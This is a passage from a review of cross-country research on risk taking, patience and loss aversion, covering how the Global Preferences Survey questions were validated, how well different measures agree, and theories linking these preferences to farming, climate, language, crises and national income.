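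This choice means the funds' decisions have little influence on the result. American funds held 45% of their money in shares, which earned 6.1 percentage points more than cash, with a standard deviation of 19%. If returns follow a bell curve, φ is the sample average of 1.42 and there is no probability weighting, the equation for shares alone gives a λ of 1.65. Halving the proportion of shares would raise λ only to 1.70, but halving the extra return would lower it to 1.33. So λ depends mainly on how well markets did in those 12 years, which included the financial crisis.

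The average λ was 1.74. Iceland, whose stock market collapsed, had a λ of −0.11, which would imply that losses were desirable, and the team excluded it from further analysis. Brazil had a λ of 0.60. The average also depends on v and rises to 2.32 when v is 2. The equations can have several solutions, and the team discarded those that made little economic sense, which may have helped keep the estimates within the usual range.

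#### Agreement and conflict with the student data

INTRA and the pension study have 27 countries in common, for which λ averages 2.01 in INTRA and 1.87 in the pension study. The rank correlation between the two sets of values is 0.38, which is barely statistically significant. This is some evidence that both capture a national trait, since students and fund managers faced completely different decisions. But the correlation is weak, and pension regulations also shape the funds' investments.

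The studies disagree about how loss aversion relates to national wealth. In the pension data, λ is higher in richer countries, while INTRA found no significant relationship and the 30-country experiment found a higher λ in poorer ones. Interest rates may explain the pension result. Cash earned about 12% a year in Brazil, 11% in Turkey and 9% in Pakistan, but less than 2% in most of Western Europe. Risky investments therefore brought little or no extra return over cash in some of the poorer countries, which leads to low estimates of loss aversion in the model.

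The statistical evidence on wealth is also weaker than it appears. Xie and colleagues matched each country's single λ with 12 years of economic data, which turns 30 values into 360 observations. When they added individualism, national income was no longer significant. The two are closely correlated (0.66), so their effects are hard to separate with only 30 countries. The positive link between λ and individualism remained when they changed v.

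### Gender and the definition of loss aversion

Bouchouicha and colleagues (2019) showed that even one data set can give conflicting results about gender, like those of INTRA and the 30-country experiment. According to *Gender effects for loss aversion* (2024), which reconsiders their work, they applied four common definitions of loss aversion to the choices of almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. Whether women appeared more loss averse than men depended on the definition.

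For example, suppose men and women both value a gain of x euros at x^0.9, but men value a loss of x euros at −2 × x^0.9 and women value it at −2.3 × x^0.8. The first euro of a loss then matters more to women than to men, but each further euro matters less because of the lower exponent.

| Measure of loss aversion | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Value of losing 1 euro relative to winning 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
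| Value of losing 20 euros relative to winning 20 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Slope of the value curve at a loss of 20 relative to a gain of 20 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| Slope just below zero relative to just above | 2.00 | Infinite |
| Win required for an even chance of losing 20, divided by 20 | 2.16 | 1.81 |

The first measure is Tversky and Kahneman's λ, and the last is INTRA's ratio if gains and losses have equal probability weights. Women are more loss averse than men on the first and fourth measures and less on the other three, even though all five measures describe the same preferences. On the first two measures, the ranking of women and men reverses at about 4 euros.

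## Whether the instruments agree with one another

Researchers may measure a preference with paid choices, hypothetical choices or self-ratings, and the results can depend on the instrument as well as on how they define the preference. Agreement between instruments can mean that a person who sounds patient in a survey also waits when the money is real, or that countries come out in the same order on every instrument. A question can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Random errors make the question a poor guide to individuals but largely cancel out in a national average, while a bias shared by a whole country does not cancel out.

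### Selecting the GPS questions in Bonn

*The Preference Survey Module* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) describes the German experiment behind the GPS questions and their weights. In two laboratory sessions a week apart, 409 students at the University of Bonn made paid choices and answered survey questions, earning 64 euros on average. For each preference, students answered the survey questions in one session and made the paid choices in the other, to keep them from simply repeating themselves.

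The paid risk task was a price list with 21 rows. In each row, students chose between a 50% chance of 8 euros and a sure amount, which rose from nothing to 8 euros over the list. For patience, they chose between money today and a larger amount in 12 months. Everyone completed two nearly identical lists for each preference, and the team averaged the switching points to reduce error. Eighty-six students switched back and forth in at least one risk list.

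Falk and colleagues then tested how well the roughly 30 candidate questions for each preference predicted the paid choices, alone and in every possible combination. They chose two questions for each preference because two gave the most accurate predictions for a separate group of 80 students. For both risk taking and patience, the best pair was a hypothetical version of the paid price list and a self-rating. The pair's correlation with the paid choices was 0.41 for risk taking and 0.59 for patience. The GPS replaced the long price lists with staircase questions, which reduced the share of variance explained by only 2 percentage points for risk taking and 4 for patience.

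Thirty questions form 435 possible pairs, so the best pair probably did well partly by luck. Among the 80 other students, the correlation was again 0.59 for patience but only 0.29 for risk taking. In such a small group, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

#### How high could the correlations be?

People do not always make the same choice twice, so even a perfect survey question could not predict the paid choices perfectly. To measure how consistent people are, Falk and colleagues had 44 people repeat the paid tasks a week later. They report values of 0.35 for risk taking and 0.67 for discounting, but the paper inconsistently describes these as correlations and as squared correlations. If they are squared, as the method suggests, the correlations between the first and repeated choices were 0.59 and 0.82. The survey questions would then predict paid choices about 70% as well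 as earlier paid choices do.

The correlation of 0.59 also means that a person's choices in paid gambles only moderately predict the same person's choices a week later. With 44 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.75. A low correlation between a survey answer and a paid choice may therefore come from unreliability in either measure.

Evidence from outside Bonn was limited when the team published this validation. In a representative sample of German adults, the self-rating of risk taking correlated at 0.25 with a paid gamble, almost the same as the 0.24 among the Bonn students for a single price list. Falk and colleagues also cite two other studies. Vieider and colleagues (2015) found that the self-rating was related to paid lottery choices in an experiment in 30 countries, and a study of 900 people in rural Thailand had a similar result. These results are better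 evidence of the direction of the relationship than of its strength, because in a sample of 900 a correlation of 0.07 is enough for statistical significance.

### The same experiment in five more countries

Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, repeated the Bonn experiment with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. They used the same paid tasks and 120 survey questions, and adjusted the payments to local food prices. Students also answered questions that checked whether they understood the tasks. For the risk task, 258 of 383 students in Kenya answered these correctly, compared with 385 of 395 in China. The main results cover only students who passed the checks, but the results for all students were similar.

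The table shows how well the two GPS questions for each preference predicted paid choices. The staircase and self-rating columns give the difference in paid choices, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in that answer, holding the other answer constant. The "score" columns give the correlation between the weighted GPS score and paid choices, calculated from the explained variance that Kosfeld and colleagues report. An asterisk marks figures that are not significant at the 5% level.

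| Country | Risk: staircase | Risk: self-rating | Risk: score | Patience: staircase | Patience: self-rating | Patience: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (original) | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| China | 0.26 | 0.06* | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Colombia | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.07* | 0.33 |
| Iran | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Kenya | 0.32 | 0.11* | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.06* | 0.21 |
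| United States | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The GPS scores are related to paid choices in all six countries, but they predict any one person's choices only weakly. If scores follow a bell curve, an American with an above-average risk score has about a 58% chance of also being above average in the paid risk task. For patience, the chance ranges from 57% in Kenya to 68% in Germany.

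The risk staircase worked about as well abroad as in Germany. The patience staircase did clearly worse in Iran and Kenya, perhaps because students choosing to wait for real money had to trust the laboratory to pay them a year later, which doesn't matter when the payment is imaginary. The laboratories guaranteed the payments and promised to adjust them for inflation, but students may have trusted these promises more in some countries than in others.

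The self-rating of risk taking was a weaker predictor in all five other countries than in Germany, but the GPS weights come from the German figures. Using the combined results from those five countries (0.26 for the staircase and 0.12 for the self-rating) would reduce the self-rating's weight in the risk score from 53% to 32%. The weights for patience would hardly change.

Kosfeld and colleagues also repeated the selection of questions in each country. For both risk taking and patience, the best two questions always included an imaginary choice about money, but the self-rating paired with it varied. For risk taking, people in Iran and the United States rated their willingness to take risks in traffic, while people in Colombia rated their willingness compared with others. If the GPS team had selected its questions in Tehran instead of Bonn, the survey would probably have similar money questions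 but a different self-rating. The choice of self-rating made little practical difference, because all of them added about equally little once the imaginary choice was included.

#### Weak self-ratings in Kenya

Neither self-rating was a significant predictor in Kenya after controlling for the staircase. An earlier study of people in low-income households there, by Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel (2020), found a similar result. Participants' answers to the GPS's hypothetical choices predicted their choices with real money, but their self-ratings predicted them poorly.

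Kosfeld and colleagues note that this study had only about 100 participants, so the self-ratings may have been too noisy to show a relationship. In a sample of 100, a true correlation of 0.2 reaches significance only about half the time. Still, the two Kenyan studies covered very different people and had similar results. The high GPS score for risk taking in sub-Saharan Africa therefore rests partly on a question that may measure risk taking poorly there, though one country cannot represent the whole region.

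### Money choices and self-ratings form separate groups

A weak correlation could mean that self-ratings measure the same thing as paid choices with more error, or that they measure something else. To find out, Kosfeld and colleagues used principal component analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Most of the self-ratings of risk taking formed one group, and the paid gambles, the staircase and the imaginary price list formed another. The measures of patience split in the same way, as did those of trust, altruism and reciprocity.

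When the team analysed all the preferences together, the money choices about risk and those about patience fell into a single group. The self-ratings of risk taking and patience fell outside it.

That phrase is a little too strong, since the analysis constructs its components to be uncorrelated. In the pooled data, each self-rating was weakly correlated with the paid measure of the same preference and almost uncorrelated with the paid measure of the other. Self-rated risk taking had a correlation of 0.23 with paid risk taking and 0.02 with paid patience. Self-rated patience had a correlation of 0.28 with paid patience and 0.04 with paid risk taking.

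The format of the questions may also explain part of the grouping. All the money choices require people to compare amounts, so people who are quick at arithmetic, or who are inattentive, may answer all of them in a similar way. This could be why the risk and patience choices group together. Format explains the self-ratings less well. If a tendency to choose high numbers had produced that group, the ratings of risk taking and patience should also have grouped together.

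### Which is the better measure of a person?

Researchers disagree about which kind of measure to trust. Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk taking and found a similar separation between self-ratings and paid choices. They favour self-ratings, while Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) favour paid choices. In the latter's representative American sample, GPS self-ratings were only weakly related to the matching paid choices, and were sometimes more closely related to paid choices about a different preference. Kosfeld and colleagues did not find such mismatches, and suggest that students may answer differently from a representative sample.

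The argument for paid choices is that they come closest to what economists mean by a preference. They show which option a person takes, such as 4 euros or an even chance of 8, whereas self-ratings only record how people describe themselves. The main argument for self-ratings is that people can draw on their experience of jobs, health, traffic and money. Falk and colleagues expect a choice about money to predict financial decisions better than it predicts other decisions, so they included both types of question.

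Self-ratings predicted behaviour outside the laboratory better than paid choices did. In the five new countries, students who rated themselves as more willing to take risks were more likely to smoke and to invest in securities, but Kosfeld and colleagues found no significant link between paid gambles and either behaviour. How someone chooses in a gamble for about 10 dollars may have little to do with whether they smoke. Paid choices predicted saving nearly as well as the self-rating did.

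This evidence favours self-ratings less than it appears to, because the students also reported their own smoking, investing and saving. Someone who likes to seem daring may exaggerate both their willingness to take risks and how much they smoke. Some of the questions also nearly repeat the behaviour they predict. For example, one of the best predictors of saving was agreement with a statement about trying hard to have extra money for unexpected expenses.

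Kosfeld and colleagues point out that such results can be interpreted in opposite ways. If self-rated risk taking predicts smoking and paid gambles do not, the self-rating may be the better measure of a trait that leads people to smoke. Or the trait may have nothing to do with smoking, in which case the paid gambles correctly show no link. More data of the same kind cannot settle this, because researchers would need to know independently whether risk preferences cause people to smoke.

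The choice of measure also affects the size of group differences. In the same data, women were less willing to take risks than men on both measures, but the gap was about twice as large in self-ratings as in paid choices. The gender gap in the GPS risk score therefore partly reflects differences in how men and women describe themselves.

### Do countries come out in the same order?

Across countries, the correlation between GPS patience and the percentage of INTRA students who waited is 0.63. If countries really differ in patience as much as their GPS scores do, and both surveys measure the same thing in similar people, the correlation should be above 0.9, even with samples of 1,000 adults and 130 students per country. Most of the shortfall must come from differences in the questions or in the people who answered them, or from biases that affect whole countries.

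Rieger and colleagues compared GPS patience with several other country-level measures. The table leaves out one study that shares only eight countries with the GPS.

| Country measure | Based on | Countries | Correlation with GPS patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA, percentage who waited | A choice between payments a month apart | 40 | 0.63 |
| INTRA, β | Amounts required after one and ten years | 40 | 0.54 |
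| INTRA, δ | The same amounts | 40 | 0.38 |
| Pace of life | Walking speed, postal service and accuracy of clocks | 23 | 0.60 |
| GLOBE, practices | Ratings of how far people plan for the future | 43 | 0.68 |
| GLOBE, values | Ratings of how far people should plan for the future | 43 | −0.54 |
| World Values Survey, long-term orientation | Importance of thrift, tradition and similar values | 61 | 0.36 |

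The pace-of-life result is useful because researchers observed behaviour, such as the speed of post office service, instead of asking questions. Mistranslation and flattering answers therefore could not distort the pace-of-life measure. However, rich countries tend to have both efficient post offices and high patience scores, so wealth could explain much of the correlation.

Long-term orientation is a poor substitute for patience, though some economists use it when they have no better measure. Its correlation with GPS patience is 0.36, so it accounts for only about 13% of the variation between countries.

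Some disagreements concern whole regions. *Time preferences and COVID-19 vaccination uptake*, a study of people in several countries, agrees with the GPS that Scandinavians are patient. But it found significantly more impatience in English-speaking countries, whereas the United States, Canada and Australia have the highest regional average for patience in the GPS. It also found that Chileans were very patient, although Latin America has the lowest regional average in the GPS.

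### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

The correlation for GLOBE, an international study of culture and leadership, is negative. In countries where people make more patient choices, they tend to rate planning for the future as less important. A likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that people answer with their own society in mind. Those who see too little planning around them want more of it, so they rate it as more important than people who are satisfied with what they see.

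Self-ratings can go wrong in a similar way when people judge themselves against those they know, which psychologists call reference bias. Suppose three people in each of two countries rate their patience this way from 0 to 10, and also say how much extra money they would want in return for waiting a year for 100 euros.

| Person | Country A: extra euros required | Country A: self-rating | Country B: extra euros required | Country B: self-rating |
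|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | 10 | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| In between | 20 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Least patient | 30 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| Average | 20 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

People in country A are much more patient than people in country B. Even the least patient person in country A would wait for a smaller reward than the most patient person in country B would. Yet the average self-rating is 5 in both countries, so the self-ratings don't show the difference.

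Within each country, the self-rating predicts the choices perfectly, so the question would pass a separate validation study in each. The results from Bonn and the five later laboratories cannot reveal this problem, because they compare students only with others in the same country.

The original Bonn question on patience asked students to rate themselves "in comparison to others". The GPS dropped those words, but respondents may still make the comparison. If they do, the effect on the scores depends on how much weight the self-ratings carry. Suppose two countries differ by 0.5 standard deviations on both staircases, and reference bias removes the whole difference from the self-ratings. Before the final rescaling, the gap in the weighted average would be 0.36 for patience (0.712 × 0.5) but only 0.24 for risk taking (0.473 × 0.5). The GPS may therefore understate differences between countries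 in risk taking more than in patience.

There is a little direct evidence of this. When Kosfeld and colleagues compared the averages of their five countries and Germany, patience measured in paid tasks was higher in countries with a higher Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, but self-rated patience showed no such pattern. Reference bias would produce this result. However, with only six countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

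In the six countries, neither the paid choices nor the self-ratings of risk taking matched Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance score. The mismatch is probably due more to that score than to the instruments.

### Combining ten measures of patience

If every instrument has its own flaws, an average of several may be better than any one of them. Rieger and colleagues combined ten patience measures from six studies into an index for 117 countries and regions. They converted each measure to standard deviations from its average across countries, then used principal component analysis to give more weight to measures that agreed more with the others. GPS patience received a weight of 0.72, compared with 0.32 for long-term orientation.

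A country's index is the weighted average of the measures available for it. For example, a country with data only on GPS patience, where it is 1 standard deviation above average, and long-term orientation, where it is 0.5 below, gets (0.72 × 1 − 0.32 × 0.5) / (0.72 + 0.32), or about 0.54.

The common factor accounts for 31% of the variation in the ten measures. Unrelated measures would give a figure of little more than 10%, so the measures do overlap, but most of the variation is specific to particular measures. The true overlap is probably larger, because most countries lack data for some measures and the team filled these gaps with averages, which weakens the correlations.

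Rieger and colleagues also report a reliability of 0.89, where 1 means perfect consistency. This figure is less solid than it looks because a standard reliability analysis uses only countries with complete data, and the two smallest studies share only five countries. Without those two studies, the reliability was 0.79.

The treatment of the GLOBE values measure also makes the index look more consistent. The measure has a negative correlation with patience but a positive weight, so the team must have reversed it, counting a country where people want more planning as less patient. That may well be right, for the reason given above, but it makes a measure that conflicts with the others appear to agree with them.

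The index is related to outcomes such as schooling and government credit ratings, though much of this reflects national wealth. Adding the index raised the explained variation in years of schooling by 39 percentage points when the team controlled for the volatility of economic growth, but by only 4 when they controlled for GDP per person. If patience makes countries rich, the 4-point figure understates its importance, but the data cannot show how much it does so.

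Rieger and colleagues warn against using the index to rank countries. High and low values offset each other in countries with several measures, so these countries usually end up closer to the middle than countries with only one. The top and bottom of a ranking would therefore contain too many countries about which little is known. They recommend giving such countries less weight in statistical analyses.

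### A synthetic data set for 116 countries

Becker and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to risk taking. They found broadly similar patterns across the available data sets, with "some systematic divergences by measurement approach". *The Cultural Geography of Choice* reports that country rankings were remarkably stable across surveys with representative samples. This excludes INTRA and the 30-country experiment, which sampled students.

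According to the summary, the differences between countries are real, not just a result of survey design or the way cultures interpret particular questions. Stable rankings make it unlikely that one badly translated question or one unrepresentative sample produced the pattern, but they are weaker evidence against biases that several surveys share. If Kenyans and Swedes each judge themselves against their neighbours, they will do so in every survey that relies on self-ratings, and those surveys will produce similar but inaccurate rankings. Five of the six authors helped to design the GPS, so a comparison by an independent team would be valuable.

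To cover more of the world, Becker and colleagues combined the GPS with the World Values Survey and other sources in a data set called Synthetic World Aggregate Preferences (SWAP). It covers 116 countries, 40 more than the GPS. Values for the additional countries come from other surveys, so their accuracy depends on how closely those surveys match the GPS. For patience, the match varies greatly by source. Long-term orientation alone would leave about 87% of the variation between countries unexplained, while INTRA's monthly choice would leave about 60%. Researchers who use SWAP to test a theory should therefore check that their result also holds in the 76 countries surveyed by the GPS.

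## Explanations for the differences between countries

The proposed causes range from prehistoric migrations to living through a financial crisis as a teenager. Most of the evidence begins with correlations between national averages. The table shows several of these correlations, which Falk and colleagues calculated from the GPS.

| National characteristic | Countries | Correlation with patience | Correlation with risk taking |
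|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 62 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Strength of family ties | 49 | −0.57 | 0.34 |
| Language requires pronouns such as "I" | 67 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Distance from the Equator | 76 | 0.48 | −0.19 |
| Share of Protestants | 76 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Language allows the present tense for future events | 68 | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| Suitability of land for crops | 73 | 0.11 | −0.18 |

With 76 countries, a correlation needs to be about 0.23 or larger to be statistically significant, if each country is an independent observation. By that standard, most of these characteristics are significantly correlated with patience, but only family ties are significantly correlated with risk taking.

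### Families that cushion a loss

In 1999, Christopher Hsee and Elke Weber reported that Chinese students chose risky investments more often than American students did, although both groups had expected the opposite. They proposed the cushion hypothesis, which holds that in a society with close family networks, relatives help someone who loses money, so a gamble is less dangerous. This difference did not appear in decisions about health or studies, which fits the hypothesis because relatives can replace lost money more easily than they can undo a failed exam.

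The GPS gives mixed support to the idea that people take more risks when relatives can cushion their losses. People are more willing to take risks in countries with strong family ties, but individualism makes no difference. The survey's only gamble had no possible loss, so if family ties affected the answers, it was probably through the self-rating.

The main objection to the family-support explanation is that China and the United States differ in many other ways. The original contrast is also hard to find in later data. Falk and colleagues describe East Asian populations as consistently risk averse, and in the 30-country experiment Chinese men valued a 50% chance of winning 20 euros only slightly more than American men did. A better test would compare people who can rely on their relatives with people in the same country who cannot. A rough version is already possible because Gallup asked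 many GPS respondents whether they had friends or relatives they could count on.

### Farming that rewarded waiting

Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, trace patience to the harvests of people's ancestors. In their model, a household can hunt, gather and farm in simple ways, which brings an income of R₀ in both halves of adult life. Or it can plant crops, live on an income of 1 in the first half and harvest R₁ in the second. If β is the weight a person gives to the future, planting is the better choice when

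β > ln R₀ / (ln R₁ − ln R₀).

With R₀ = 1.2 and R₁ = 1.5, only people with a β above 0.82 plant. The number of children depends on income in the second half of adult life, so planters have 1.25 times as many children as non-planters. If planters start as half of the population and children follow their parents' choice, planters make up about 90% after ten generations.

Galor and Özak's model predicts that rich harvests leave a more patient population than modest ones, but this selection alone would have the opposite effect. If R₁ rises to 2, the threshold falls to 0.36, so less patient people also plant and have large families. The model predicts greater patience because Galor and Özak also assume that a good harvest teaches people to value waiting, and that parents pass this attitude on.

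To test the theory, they estimated how many calories per hectare the climate would allow with rain-fed farming and few inputs. They could not rely on actual harvests, because patient farmers may get better ones. Across 87 countries, an increase of one standard deviation in the potential yield of people's ancestral homelands went with a long-term orientation score 13 points higher on Hofstede's scale from 0 to 100, or about half a standard deviation.

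The exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492 provides a more demanding test, because some other feature of a region is less likely to explain both its gain in yield from the new crops and its people's attitudes. A region gained only if a new crop yielded more than the best crop it already had. Galor and Özak found that long-term orientation was about 10 points higher for each standard deviation of this gain, holding the earlier yield constant.

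The effect also seems to persist when people migrate. When Galor and Özak compared the yield where a population lives now with the yield where its ancestors lived, only the ancestral yield mattered. Among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country, those whose parents came from countries with high yields were more long-term oriented.

The main weakness of Galor and Özak's study is its measure, Hofstede's long-term orientation, which covers more than patience and has a correlation of only 0.44 with GPS patience. Hofstede's measure makes Eastern Europe and Asia look considerably more patient than the GPS does. GPS patience is almost unrelated to how suitable a country's land is for crops (correlation 0.11, 95% interval about −0.12 to 0.33). This simple correlation does not refute the theory, because Galor and Özak compared countries within continents and controlled for geography.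 But past harvests may have shaped how much people value thrift without changing how willing they are to wait for money.

### Bad weather and loss aversion

Galor and Viacheslav Savitskiy applied similar reasoning to loss aversion in *Climatic Roots of Loss Aversion* (2018). For a family close to starvation, a bad harvest can end the family line, while an equally large surplus adds only a few children. Such conditions should favour people who give losses extra weight. How strongly the conditions favour them depends on whether a bad season hits everyone at once.

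Suppose cautious families have one surviving child per parent in every generation, while bold families have 1.6 after a good harvest and 0.5 after a bad one, and good and bad harvests are equally likely. If each family's harvest is independent of the others', half of the bold families do well in each generation and their numbers grow by 5% per generation. If all families have good and bad harvests at the same time, one good and one bad generation multiply the bold families' numbers by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so they slowly die out.

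Galor and Savitskiy found stronger loss aversion among people whose ancestors lived where bad weather struck large areas at once. People whose ancestors lived in more variable climates came closer to weighing losses and gains equally.

The theory is plausible but hard to test with national data on loss aversion. The GPS has no such data, and the student surveys give conflicting results on where loss aversion is highest. My example would also favour caution about risks in general, so it does not explain loss aversion in particular.

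### Grammar and the future

The economist Keith Chen argued in 2013 that the way a language expresses the future affects saving. German speakers can say "Morgen regnet es" ("tomorrow it rains"), while English speakers normally say that it will rain. If people use the same tense for today and tomorrow, the future may feel closer, and giving something up for it may seem easier.

In the GPS, average patience is higher in countries whose languages allow the present tense for future events. Falk and colleagues found the same link among people in the same country who answered in different languages. This within-country link is the best evidence for Chen's hypothesis that language affects patience, because differences between countries in laws, wealth or climate cannot explain it. However, people who speak different languages in one country often also differ in religion, income and family history.

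English does not fit Chen's hypothesis well. Chen classed it among the languages that require speakers to mark the future, yet the United States, Canada and Australia have the highest regional average for patience. Classifying languages also takes some judgement. Falk and colleagues left out Persian after corresponding with Chen, who had first put it in the same group as English.

Another grammatical feature casts more doubt on the theory. Patience has a higher correlation (0.57) with whether a language requires pronouns, which has no obvious connection with time. Researchers had expected that feature to affect how people treat others, but in the GPS it was unrelated to altruism, trust and reciprocity across countries. Both features may simply identify northern European languages, whose speakers share much of their history. In 2015, Chen retested his findings on saving with the linguists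 Seán Roberts and James Winters. The link was weaker once they allowed for how closely languages are related, and it was not significant in the strictest tests.

### Populations that separated long ago

Ancestral distance is the time since two populations last had a common ancestor. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, populations with greater ancestral distance differ more in both patience and risk taking. They have had more time to develop different customs and have lived in different environments. The paper's summary mentions the stability of past climates and pre-industrial harvests as two of the influences.

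Ancestral distance can predict how much two populations differ, but not which one is more patient. Predicting that requires another theory, such as Galor and Özak's. Ancestral distance also doesn't show whether parents pass on preferences through genes or upbringing, although Becker and colleagues point to evidence of cultural transmission.

*Have Preferences Become More Similar Worldwide?*, which uses the Global Preferences Survey (GPS), finds that preferences differ less between countries among younger people than among older people. If the differences were fixed, they should be about as large in both groups. The change between generations is too fast to be genetic, which suggests that recent living conditions matter.

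Age could explain part of this result, because patience declines steadily with age in poorer countries but at first rises in OECD countries. Gaps between rich and poor countries could therefore grow during early adulthood in every generation, and young people would be more alike across countries than older people even if nothing had changed over time.

### Shocks during adolescence

Bertermann (2026), in *The Adolescent Origins of Patience*, used the GPS to study how natural disasters, inflation crises and government defaults affect patience. People who experienced these events between the ages of 13 and 17 were less patient later in life. He detected no effect of such events at other ages.

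If a country had an inflation crisis in 1990, someone born there in 1975 was 15 at the time, and someone born there in 1965 was 25. Both speak the same language, live under the same government and have the same farming ancestors, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Bertermann makes many such comparisons across the 76 countries.

The effect of a crisis may not depend on people becoming poorer. Bertermann found a similar pattern among children of immigrants in Germany when the crisis took place in their parents' country of origin. These children heard about it from relatives but did not live through it. This suggests a psychological effect, though some families may also have sent money home and had less to spend.

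*Shocks disrupt patience growth in children and youth* (Sutter, 2026) describes related evidence from younger children. Patience usually grows during childhood in rich countries, but in Bangladesh it declined between the ages of 7 and 18, mainly among those exposed to shocks such as natural disasters. A major flood in Germany in 2013 also slowed or reversed the usual growth. This does not necessarily conflict with Bertermann's findings, which cover a narrower age range, because the effects of shocks in early childhood may fade.

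The age at which experiences most affect preferences may be different for risk taking. *Scarred by Nature* (2025) finds that people who experienced natural disasters in early adulthood were more risk averse later in life.

A single crisis can explain only a small part of the gap between countries. Only five birth cohorts are aged 13 to 17 during a one-year crisis, and they later make up perhaps a tenth of all adults. Even if the crisis lowered their patience by 0.3 standard deviations, the national average would fall by 0.03. The United States, Canada and Australia are 0.9 standard deviations more patient than Latin America. To account for much of that gap, shocks would have to hit one generation after another, or affect people who did not experience them as adolescents.

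### Patience, schooling and national income

Patience is more strongly related to income than to most of the proposed causes. In the GPS, average patience alone accounts for 39% of the variation between countries in the logarithm of GDP per person (a correlation of 0.62). A country whose patience is 0.37 standard deviations higher, a typical difference from the world average, has about 2.6 times the GDP per person. When Falk and colleagues controlled for climate and geography, the factor was about 1.9.

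The relationships within countries are much weaker. A person who is one standard deviation more patient than a compatriot is about 15% more likely to have saved in the past year (31% rather than 27%). The same difference in patience is associated with 0.07 of a step more education on a three-step scale (roughly primary, secondary and higher education). The education difference falls to 0.03 in comparisons within regions that also control for income, mathematical skill and other characteristics. The link is positive in more than 90% of countries.

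National patience may affect income more than these figures suggest, because measurement errors weaken the correlation among individuals and a worker may earn more when colleagues are also well educated. But the correlation among countries could also be larger because higher income makes people more patient, or because something else, such as reliable government, increases both.

### Why are people in richer countries not bolder?

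*The Cultural Geography of Choice* reports that people with higher incomes are more willing to take risks, while average willingness is often lower in more developed countries. Both patterns can be true at once. For example, two people in a poor country with incomes of 2,000 and 4,000 dollars a year might have risk scores of 0.2 and 0.4, while two people in a rich country with incomes of 30,000 and 60,000 dollars could have scores of −0.2 and 0. The person with the higher income is more willing to take risks in each country, but the average score is lower in the rich country (−0.1, compared with 0.3 in the poor one).

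Such a pattern can arise only if some factor other than income makes people in the rich country more cautious and its effect outweighs that of their higher incomes.

The link between greater risk taking and lower GDP per person is clear among the students whom l'Haridon and Vieider tested, but in the GPS average risk taking alone accounts for only 1% of the variation in log GDP per person. When Falk and colleagues held patience, trust and willingness to punish unfairness constant, countries whose people took more risks were significantly poorer. A country with risk taking 0.3 standard deviations higher had about a third less GDP per person. This relationship was no longer significant after they controlled for climate and geography.

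Stake sizes and disasters make the greater risk tolerance found in poor countries harder to explain, because both should make people there more cautious. L'Haridon and Vieider adjusted prizes to local prices, so the equivalent of 20 euros was worth more relative to income for most students in poor countries, and larger stakes usually make people more cautious. Poor countries also often suffer badly from disasters, which should make people more risk averse if *Scarred by Nature* is right.

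The cushion hypothesis fits the general pattern of greater risk taking in poorer countries, because family ties tend to be stronger there. The student experiment supports it only in part. On average, students in poorer countries were more willing to gamble when they could only lose, as the hypothesis predicts, but also when they could only win and had no loss to cushion. In the one gamble that combined a possible win with a possible loss, they were no more willing to take the risk than students in richer countries.

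#### Telling cause from effect

Patience could make a country rich by encouraging saving and education, but wealth could also make people patient, since those who can pay this month's rent find it easier to wait. Bertermann's results support some influence in this second direction, because inflation crises and defaults changed people's patience rather than resulting from it.

To separate the effect of income on patience from the effect of patience on income, researchers need a change in one that the other did not cause. To test whether income affects patience, they could give money to randomly chosen households and measure their patience several years later. To test whether patience affects income, they could train children in randomly chosen schools to plan ahead and follow their earnings as adults. Repeating the GPS in the same countries would also show whether patience rises before or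 after income, although a third cause could still affect both.

None of these tests would fully explain differences between nations. A grant to one household does not change the country's banks or courts, and a school programme does not change the whole workforce. Studies of immigrants help because they compare people from many backgrounds who live under the same conditions. But people who emigrate may already be more patient or more willing to take risks than those who stay.

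### Neighbouring countries are not separate cases

Most statistical tests assume that each observation adds new information. Sweden, Norway and Denmark have similar languages, religions, incomes and institutions, so a theory that fits one will probably fit the other two. Former colonies can also resemble their colonisers, even across an ocean. A sample of 76 countries therefore provides less information than 76 unrelated cases would.

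As a rough illustration, suppose the 76 countries form 19 groups of four similar countries, and group membership accounts for 80% of the variation in both patience and some proposed cause. Chance correlations between the two would then be as large as with 26 independent countries (76 / (1 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.8)). To be significant, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.39 rather than 0.23. The correlation between patience and individualism would still be significant, but those between patience and the future tense and between risk taking and family ties would not.

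Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, used simulated data for 236 nations to measure the problem. They created pairs of traits that had no effect on each other, but each trait had similar values in nearby countries. A sound test should find a significant relationship between such traits about 5% of the time. The table shows how often the tests found one when both traits were strongly clustered geographically.

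| Method | False relationships found |
|---|---|
| No control for location | 77% |
| Control for latitude | More than 50% |
| Comparison within continents | 35% |
| Model of distances between countries | 23% |
| Control for the average of the proposed cause within 2,000 km | 6% |

The last method often misses real relationships of moderate size. When traits were similar because of shared cultural ancestry, ordinary tests found false relationships 36% of the time. Only models that accounted for how closely countries' languages are related solved that problem.

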